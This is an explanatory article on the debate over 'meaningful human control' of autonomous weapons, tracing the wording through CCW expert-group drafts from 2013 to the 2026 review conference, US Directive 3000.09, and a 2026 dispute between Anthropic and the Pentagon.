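# The contested meaning of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons

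## The weapons, the law and three test cases

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator doing so. Some armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer ones search for targets on land. Most governments agree that people must keep some form of control over these weapons, best known as "meaningful human control". Since 2013, states, armed forces, the Red Cross and campaign groups have argued over what the phrase requires. Some hold that an officer can meet the requirement entirely before launch, by choosing the weapon, the kind of target and the area. Others hold that a person must be able to step in while the weapon operates.

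### What the weapons do

The user of an ordinary guided missile picks out a particular tank or building, while the user of an autonomous weapon picks only a kind of object and the weapon's surroundings determine the rest. Sensors take readings, software compares them with a stored target profile (such as the signal of a certain radar, or the speed and heading of a missile), and a match triggers the attack. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the core problem is that people who activate the weapon do not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

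In the definition, "identify" roughly means to recognise that an object matches the profile, "select" means to choose that object as the target, and "engage" means to fire at it or fly into it. Other functions that a machine performs alone do not count, so a drone that navigates by itself to coordinates a person chose is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, however advanced its navigation.

The Pentagon classifies a weapon as autonomous mainly by whether it selects its own targets. Its definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including those that an operator supervises and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that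 an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks, because the Pentagon has not specified how tightly bounded a group must be.

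The long-serving examples defend ships and bases. Many navies mount the Phalanx gun, which by itself searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. On land, the US Army's C-RAM does similar work against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, but an operator certifies the target in the short time before the gun fires. Patriot anti-missile batteries belong in a different category, at least as The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* describes them, because the system selects the target but does not fire until a person presses "Confirm".

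A loitering munition, by contrast, circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy has been able to do this against radar transmitters since the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly find, choose and strike targets where jamming has cut the radio link. There is often little evidence of what such drones do in the field. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

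An observer also can't always tell from the hardware whether a weapon is autonomous, because the same machine can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can run a whole mission by themselves, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

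### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers often describe control by a person's place relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A weapon with a human *in the loop* attacks only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and attacks without human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch set out these definitions for weapons in 2012, and the vocabulary has since spread widely. American officials have often reassured audiences that a human will always be in the loop, but *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) points out that this has never been Pentagon policy.

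The US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli, in *The End of the Loop* (2026), argues with good reason that the Pentagon should drop the labels altogether. Which label applies depends largely on what one includes in the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the management of speed and distance, even though the car is the same in both cases.

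Weapons raise the same difficulty with more at stake. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that take orders from a pilot flying nearby. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a person who gives only an initial order as out of the loop. The American jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, because people wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. A simpler case is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, thinks a commander's ability to switch the gun off does not amount to supervision, because the gun selects and engages targets on its own once it is on. But Reitinger treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as a matter of degree.

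The labels also don't specify how good the human's control must be. "In the loop" applies equally to an operator who understands the situation and could refuse and to one who presses a button whenever a light comes on. DiNapoli quotes a former C-RAM operator who said that pressing the authorising button in the short time available comes close to the limit of human reaction. Formal consent to a strike is *nominal approval* when the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to genuinely refuse, but that person is still "in the loop".

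People also make many decisions before the cycle begins. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli uses the accident to show that people who look only at the operator miss how the designers shaped what the crew could understand and do, an influence that no loop label would have covered.

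The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* offers a more useful division, between control over the rules a weapon follows and control over how it carries them out when it fires. The argument over autonomous weapons is largely about this division. A person has *direct control* by acting on the weapon while it operates, and *indirect control* through design, settings, orders and limits fixed beforehand. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, adds "over-the-loop" for a human with strategic oversight but little fine control, and "beside-the-loop" for a human working in partnership with the system. These labels are understandable but less useful, because a commander cannot use them to determine how much oversight is enough.

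### The forum in Geneva

States have discussed the question mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counted 128 states parties in November 2026. The convention is a framework, and its parties set the rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. There are five so far, and most of the parties that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have sought a sixth.

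The parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an openly critical account of the treaty's review conference that November, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At about half past three on the last night, "elaborate" replaced it. The consensus rule gives a small minority great power over vocabulary and rewards wording that each state can read in its own way.

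A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done most of the drafting. The parties created it after three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and it first met in 2017. States outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also take part, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to draw up an agreed "set of elements" for a possible instrument and to leave open whether it would be legally binding, so delegations could work on the text while they still disagreed on that question.

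Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, gathered the proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists two versions of the text for the 2026 sessions, dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, followed by draft reports of 7 July and 3 September and the final report. The group adopted the final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the chair in the automatic transcript of the preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group can only make recommendations, and the treaty's parties decide what to do with them. It calls its subject "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and characterises them much as the definition at the start of this section does.

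### The law and who must apply it

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Boulanin and colleagues say it is undisputed that people must comply with IHL when they use autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most here.

Under the rule of *distinction*, the parties to a conflict must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may attack only combatants, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting.

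*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that can be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

*Precautions in attack* are required before and during a strike. Those responsible must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

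The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) places these duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". According to Boulanin and colleagues, the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must comply with the rules on attacks. These people may be a staff officer, a commander and an operator, each with part of the relevant knowledge.

Autonomy makes the duties harder to meet because the rules call for judgement about a particular situation. Nobody can put a family's lives and the loss of an enemy radar on one numerical scale, and the right judgement may change within minutes. A lawful target can also stop being one. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying only civilians again before the strike. A person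 who launches an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements in advance and rely on the assumptions behind them still being true when the weapon strikes.

Even the moment an attack begins is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when someone activates the weapon, since from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. A rival view is that it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If activation starts the attack, a weapon that searches for two hours is attacking throughout, and its users must be able to answer for the full two hours.

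### The phrase and its readings

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and positions on it, or on rival wording, range from permissive to strict. In September 2026, according to automatic United Nations transcripts, Russia told the preparatory talks that human control matters for compliance with IHL but that states should choose its forms and methods, and Türkiye said that the GGE's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The US Department of Defense avoids the phrase and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The ICRC wants specific limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. Austria insists that humans must always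 remain in control and warns against many differing national interpretations. The scholar Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, asks for a trained, well-informed and accountable person with enough time to deliberate before any lethal decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that may help bridge such positions. They also value it for shifting the debate from where automation ends and autonomy begins to how much control people should exert.

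### Three test cases

The readings are easier to compare on fixed facts. The three cases here are invented, though each resembles systems that armed forces have used.

In the *ship-defence case*, a warship's crew expects a missile attack and switches the ship's missile-defence system to automatic. The system fires within seconds of the radar picking up an incoming missile. The crew is watching and can switch the system off, but has no time to consider the individual shot. This role is usually called being "on the loop". The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, expressly permitted supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for the crew to handle.

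In the *search case*, a commander launches a loitering munition against enemy air-defence radars. It searches a 20-by-20-kilometre area for two hours and dives on a radar that matches its target profile. No person takes any further decision after launch, so humans are out of the loop. The ICRC counts military radars among the objects that are military by nature, so there is little doubt about the kind of target. But nobody knows at launch which radar the munition will find, when it will find it, or who will be standing nearby.

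In the *approval case*, software sifts surveillance data and nominates targets. An officer examines each nomination for about 20 seconds and approves it, and a strike follows. This is the only one of the three cases with a human in the loop. The weapon that carries out the strike need not be autonomous. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, distinguishes systems that help people identify targets from weapons that select and attack targets without further approval. Under that distinction, the approval case falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

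## How the wording changed from 2013 to 2026

The British organisation Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in April 2013 to rule out control that exists only in name, which may be all the officer in the approval case has. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied in a paper on UK policy that the assurance was worth little until the government explained what that control consisted of. It asked for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over each individual attack.

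The group reasoned from two premises. The first is that hardly anyone accepts a machine applying force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, with no real awareness of the situation, does not control the attack in any substantive sense. If both premises hold, there is a threshold somewhere between these situations, and the word "meaningful" refers to it without specifying where it is. Article 36 did suggest some requirements. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target, the area and the likely effects, a person has to take a positive action to start the attack, and people have to be accountable for the outcome.

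In a paper for the expert meeting of April 2016, Article 36 conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" could serve a similar purpose. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure. In 2024 the chair of the Geneva talks settled on "context-appropriate", which is close to the wording Article 36 had decided against.

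### From "control" to "interaction"

States took up autonomous weapons in the CCW at the end of 2013. The mandate, as quoted by Digital Watch, was for the chair to convene an informal meeting on "questions related to emerging technologies", and it did not mention control. At that meeting, in May 2014, many delegations found Article 36's phrase useful and others wanted to study it further. American delegates offered the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the following years. By the third informal meeting, in April 2016, the experts could agree only that views on "appropriate human involvement" with regard to lethal force were of critical importance, wording that avoids both "control" and "judgment".

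The GGE's guiding principles avoided them too. The group finished a list of ten "possible" principles in 2018. The treaty's parties adopted the final version in November 2019, according to the SIPRI yearbook. Article 36 (2019) noted that the experts had added only paragraph (c) in the intervening year. That paragraph covers the human role in terms of "human-machine interaction". Such interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. Its "quality and extent" depend, among other things, on the circumstances of the operation and on the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole.

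Interaction is a much weaker notion than control. A programmer who writes a target profile interacts with the weapon, and so does a technician who loads it. In the search case, the commander's choice of area and duration would clearly count as interaction, but so would much less involvement. Elsewhere in the eleven principles, the word "control" appears only in the military phrase "command and control". France and Germany nevertheless presented the list as a political declaration through their Alliance for Multilateralism, and Article 36 criticised this relabelling.

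Stronger language appeared in the next few years but did not become agreed text. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists elements that the group considered as a possible basis for consensus. One was a duty on states to ensure that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", including through constraints on the weapon. This would require a particular person to judge a particular situation, which principle (c) does not.

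The reports of 2022 and 2023 did not make meaningful human control a requirement either. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with the mandate given by the treaty's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The verb "elaborate" would matter again in 2026. The 2023 report was more concrete. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises it as saying that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle and should, where necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Later drafts kept this list of limits almost unchanged, while the term for human control changed far more.

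### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties also asked for the "set of elements" described earlier. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing on the chair's working method, calls this the group's first three-year mandate and says the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. At the second session of 2024, In den Bosch proposed a rolling text. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists a version of 26 November 2024, partial revisions in March 2025, a full update on 12 May and several redrafts of the opening section that September.

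Throughout these versions the chair's formula was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It could attract support because it combined "judgement", the American word, with "control", the word used by campaigners and many governments, and because "context-appropriate" allowed different requirements for a ship's gun and a loitering munition. Delegations still argued about its meaning. The chair wrote a background paper on the phrase. Eleven European states, including France and Germany, submitted a paper on the "human element", and eleven other states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, submitted draft articles based on IHL. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes the term's meaning as a subject of technical debate at the September session.

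The version of 18 December 2025 shows the formula at its fullest. According to the text from the GGE on LAWS, such judgement and control "is needed" if the weapons' use and effects are to comply with international law, and with IHL above all. States "should ensure" it through five measures, among others:

- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
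- The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it contains a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
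- States confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The search case would pass most of this list before launch, because the commander has set an area, a time limit and a type of target, and the munition can strike only once. Because of the "and/or", a self-destruct timer would satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could call the munition back. So the December wording did not require that a person be able to step in, though it later looked strong beside its successors. Its last measure was also looser than some of its supporters wanted. The ICRC cites that measure as a precedent for restricting targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars, but the December version does not contain those words.

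### The July draft

At the end of the March 2026 session, the chair explained how the rolling text would become part of a report. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said the elements could go in the report's conclusions or in an annex, where the experts had put the guiding principles, and he chose the conclusions. He also said he did not envisage any recommendations about what should happen after September, but the final report included two.

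He issued another rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July. By then "context-appropriate" had gone, which left "human judgement and control" in paragraph 36. China later read out what it called the original formulation, which stated that both "are needed" if the use of LAWS is to comply with international law, and above all with IHL. Norway noted that the draft also made clear that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. That disclaimer probably did more to reassure the states that feared a new legal standard than "context-appropriate" had. Removing the adjective could still be read as making the text stricter, because the phrase had left each state room to decide what suited its own context.

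The verb also changed, from "is needed" in December to "are needed", so the text no longer treated judgement and control as a single thing. Israel objected to treating them as one because, in its view, this strongly suggested ongoing human control over the weapon's operation.

Supporters of strict rules mostly wanted to keep the July draft. The ICRC regretted the loss of the limit on targets but called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked delegations to keep the detailed measures under paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. Both had reason to fear that any further change would weaken it.

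### "Control and human judgment"

During the final session, which began on 31 August, In den Bosch put new wording for paragraphs 35 to 38 on the screen. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate. Paragraph 36 now called for "control and human judgment" and said that people exercise such control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL.

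In "human judgement and control", the word "human" applies to both nouns, but after the reversal it applies only to judgement. Pakistan's delegate warned that the new order could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Other remarks gave this warning some basis. The British delegate told the same meeting that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed, and the Finnish delegate spoke of a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" as a means of aborting an attack.

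The chair's second sentence does specify that human beings exercise control, and Greece accepted the reversal for that reason. The new order alone therefore does not show that the human has been removed from control.

The proviso matters more. Norway objected that it made a decision before activation look sufficient in every case, although the law sometimes requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate said a state could therefore satisfy the whole paragraph by determining in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of how well it could constrain the weapon afterwards. On that reading, the commander in the search case has done everything the paragraph requires by the time the weapon is launched. Ireland proposed alternative wording on what must remain possible after launch.

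Opinion on the order did not follow the usual alliances. The United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and Australia supported the reversal. China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wanted the original order back, and China's delegate said that human control should be the core of the paragraph. Canada, Bulgaria and Norway preferred the July wording but would accept the reversal if the rest of the package stayed the same. Norway's delegate called even "human judgment and control" a major concession. Belgium's delegate said the phrase was already a compromise for the many delegations, including Belgium's, that had first asked for meaningful human control.

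The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September. He had deleted the old paragraph 34, under which states would refrain from making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall" and a softer verb might have weakened existing duties. The human-control paragraph therefore became paragraph 35. In that day's transcript, also from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said its wording reflected the previous evening's discussion. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the draft. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions.

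| Date | Text | Words for the human role |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Article 36's paper on UK policy | "meaningful human control" over individual attacks |
| April 2016 | Recommendations of the third informal meeting | "appropriate human involvement" |
| November 2019 | Eleven guiding principles, paragraph (c) | "human-machine interaction" |
| November 2024 to December 2025 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
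| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report, paragraph 36 | "human judgement and control" |
| Week of 31 August 2026 | Chair's additional suggestions, paragraph 36 | "control and human judgment", exercised "directly or indirectly" |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | "control and human judgment" |

### The last day and the reported deletions

On Friday 4 September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' resistance had put agreement in doubt. That afternoon the chair held a short formal meeting, then suspended it and stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a conference run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

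Three weeks later, on 26 September, the *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of several safeguards at the end of the talks. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had reviewed. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the intensive rewriting took place in the final 15 hours. A fuller summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

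According to these summaries, the diplomats removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The successive drafts and the accounts of the adopted report support the first two claims.

| Subject | 18 December 2025 | July draft and early September 2026 | Adopted report |
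|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of these words | Required in paragraph 39(c) | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" in the first measure | Still in the measure on the chain of command | Absent |
| Making and acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph 34, until the chair deleted it on 3 September | Absent |
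| Design and development | Rules apply to design, development and use | References present | References absent |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |

The timing also fits. When the chair presented his revised draft on Thursday morning, he said he had kept the disputed terms in paragraph 39 and clarified them because many delegations valued them. They were gone by the time the text was adopted. The deletion was a loss compared with the July draft, but it returned this part of the document to roughly where it had stood nine months earlier, in the December text, which contained none of the four words.

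The claim about human review is harder to confirm. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, but the December text contains no such requirement. Its nearest equivalent is the human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Human Rights Watch described a similar part of paragraph 36 in the July draft, under which a responsible chain of command ensures that a human can assess compliance. A commander could make that assessment once, before launch, for every target a munition might find. A rule requiring a person to review each target would also be odd in a text about weapons that choose targets without an operator. The newspaper's sources may have had this assessment clause in mind, in which case "human review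 of targets" overstates what the diplomats removed.

Human Rights Watch's account may also need a small correction. It describes the report as narrowed from all international law to IHL alone. But according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented the adopted elements a few days later. The American delegation had proposed that phrase during the session, and Australia's delegate thought it would also cover the law of state responsibility. If the chair's summary followed the text, the report was narrowed, but by less than Human Rights Watch describes.

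Some of the changes did not come from the United States or Russia. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for late and partly fundamental alterations, which is consistent with the newspaper's account. But the chair had gone back to "control and human judgment" earlier in the week, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and Australia. He also dropped the limit on the number of engagements from his suggestions, which Denmark welcomed and Nigeria and Norway opposed. China wanted to remove the references to scale, duration and geographical scope. The American delegate proposed shorter language on the chain of command that left out ethics, but also argued that people must actually limit a weapon's effects where the law requires it, not just be able to. The description of two powers stripping an otherwise settled text on its last night is accurate for the predictability clause but much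 less accurate for the wording on human control.

Delegations and campaigners soon interpreted the adopted phrase in different ways. Türkiye had put on record before the adoption that the phrase set no new legal standard. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report for affirming that "human control and judgment" are required, a wording that puts "human" back in front of both nouns.

### The November mandate

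The group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Deciding how to continue was harder, because states disagreed about whether the elements were the start of a treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the growth to September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the treaty. After the September session Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties, a majority. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing,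 and the ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027.

Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye's delegate said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The United Kingdom favoured a new mandate that built on the report and could win broad support, and China asked for one acceptable to everybody.

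On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to elaborate an instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had watered down the result, which left open whether future measures would be binding. The 2023 mandate had covered only the elements of an instrument, so the majority gained a deadline and a commitment to produce the instrument itself. The majority did not get the word "negotiate", which Russia had refused. The substitute, "elaborate", had also been the verb in the 2021 mandate, under which the experts produced reports but no instrument.

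## Human judgement exercised through command: the United States and states close to it

American officials hold that people control force mainly by making judgements, giving orders and designing weapons. On this view, a commander who understands a weapon, sends it against a suitable kind of target in a suitable area and answers for the result may have done everything the law requires, even if nobody can steer the weapon afterwards. Israel, Australia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom defend versions of this view, but they disagree with the United States and with each other about how much a person must always do.

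### Why an order can be better than a switch

The fullest statement of the view is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper that the United States submitted to the GGE in August 2018. Its central claim is that machines should help carry out what commanders and operators intend. The United States argued that a focus on "control" would obscure this.

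In one example, an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. The operator has a great deal of control but exercises hardly any judgement. The other example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American fighter aircraft. When the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the software takes over, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot has less control during those seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants, even if the pilot has fainted.

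Older weapons support the argument. An artillery crew can do nothing about a shell once it is in the air, yet few people would say that the crew doesn't control its fire. The crew knows what the shell does and has chosen where it should land. A shell that can correct its own course for wind will land closer to the chosen point, although nobody takes part in the correction. A rule that required a person to control the weapon throughout its flight would prohibit this more accurate shell but could allow a drone whose exhausted operator is watching a poor video link.

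The law also requires someone to judge proportionality before the effects occur, because the test concerns the harm that an attacker expects. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate told the experts in September 2026 that the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction.

American officials add that autonomy can spare civilians. In another paper from 2018, they gave as examples munitions that disarm themselves and uncrewed vehicles that can hold their fire for longer because no crew is at risk. The U.S. government's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the same body, set out practices meant to connect a commander's judgement to what the weapon does. Forces test the weapon rigorously and train commanders and operators to understand its likely effects. Doctrine sets out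 how to use it responsibly and gives superiors a standard for holding them to account. Lawyers take part during development and review the weapon again when engineers modify it or officers find a new use for it.

This is a good argument against equating control with a switch, but it is less convincing as an argument that an order is enough. The collision-avoidance software serves an intention that hardly ever varies, since pilots do not want to hit the ground. A commander's intention to destroy enemy radars comes with conditions, such as that no ambulance is parked beside the radar, and the commander may not have thought of all of them. Software can therefore carry out the order as stated and still violate a condition that the commander did not state.

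Delegation between people is also an imperfect model for delegation to weapons. Commanders have always relied on others to carry out their orders, but a soldier who finds a school bus at the target can understand why the order no longer makes sense, and has legal duties of their own. A munition has no such duties and can detect only what its designers built it to detect. The case for command is therefore strongest where little can change between the order and the strike, or where the commander has foreseen what might change and set limits accordingly.

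### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had adopted the idea as internal policy before American diplomats took it to Geneva. It issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, and a revised version has been in force since January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

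The directive does not say what level of human judgement is appropriate. American officials argue that no single level suits every weapon and situation, or even every function within one weapon. That is partly reasonable, since a ship's gun and a loitering munition call for different levels. But the directive sets no minimum for how much a commander must know about the target area, how recent the information must be or how much time a person needs to think. The Pentagon decides these matters case by case, and outsiders rarely see the reasoning. Sri Lanka's delegate objected to a similar reliance on context in the UN draft, warning that armed forces could invoke the operational context to lower the threshold.

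The sentence is also a rule about design, so a weapon can comply with it even if the operator fails to exercise the judgement the design allows. The directive deals with use separately, by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

Some of its other requirements are more specific. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Engineers can therefore test whether a weapon stays within those intentions. For example, a munition meant to search for two hours fails the test if it keeps searching after that.

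Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development begins and again before it enters service, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing it. By the second, the test results should be available, and the training, the doctrine and an interface that operators can understand should be ready.

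The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles or vessels from sudden or massed attacks, provided that the supervised weapons select equipment and not people as targets. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

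The 2023 revision made few other substantive changes. mtqnews' *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023), a short notice based on a Pentagon news report, described the core of the policy as unchanged. The revision added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to help officials prepare for reviews. It also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in its definitions, though it defines an operator as a person.

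The directive sets conditions on autonomous weapons and names the officials who can approve exceptions. It does not ban any class of these weapons, though many people believe it does. Because it is internal policy, a later administration can rewrite it.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to rewrite the directive

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American supplier of the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The directive contained no such limit. The government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026).

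Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon thought a contractor should not be able to decide which lawful operations go ahead.

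Both sides supported human involvement, and both could use the American reading to support their position. Amodei doubted that the software would do what a commander intended. Pentagon officials insisted that the judgement belonged to the chain of command, which does not include a vendor.

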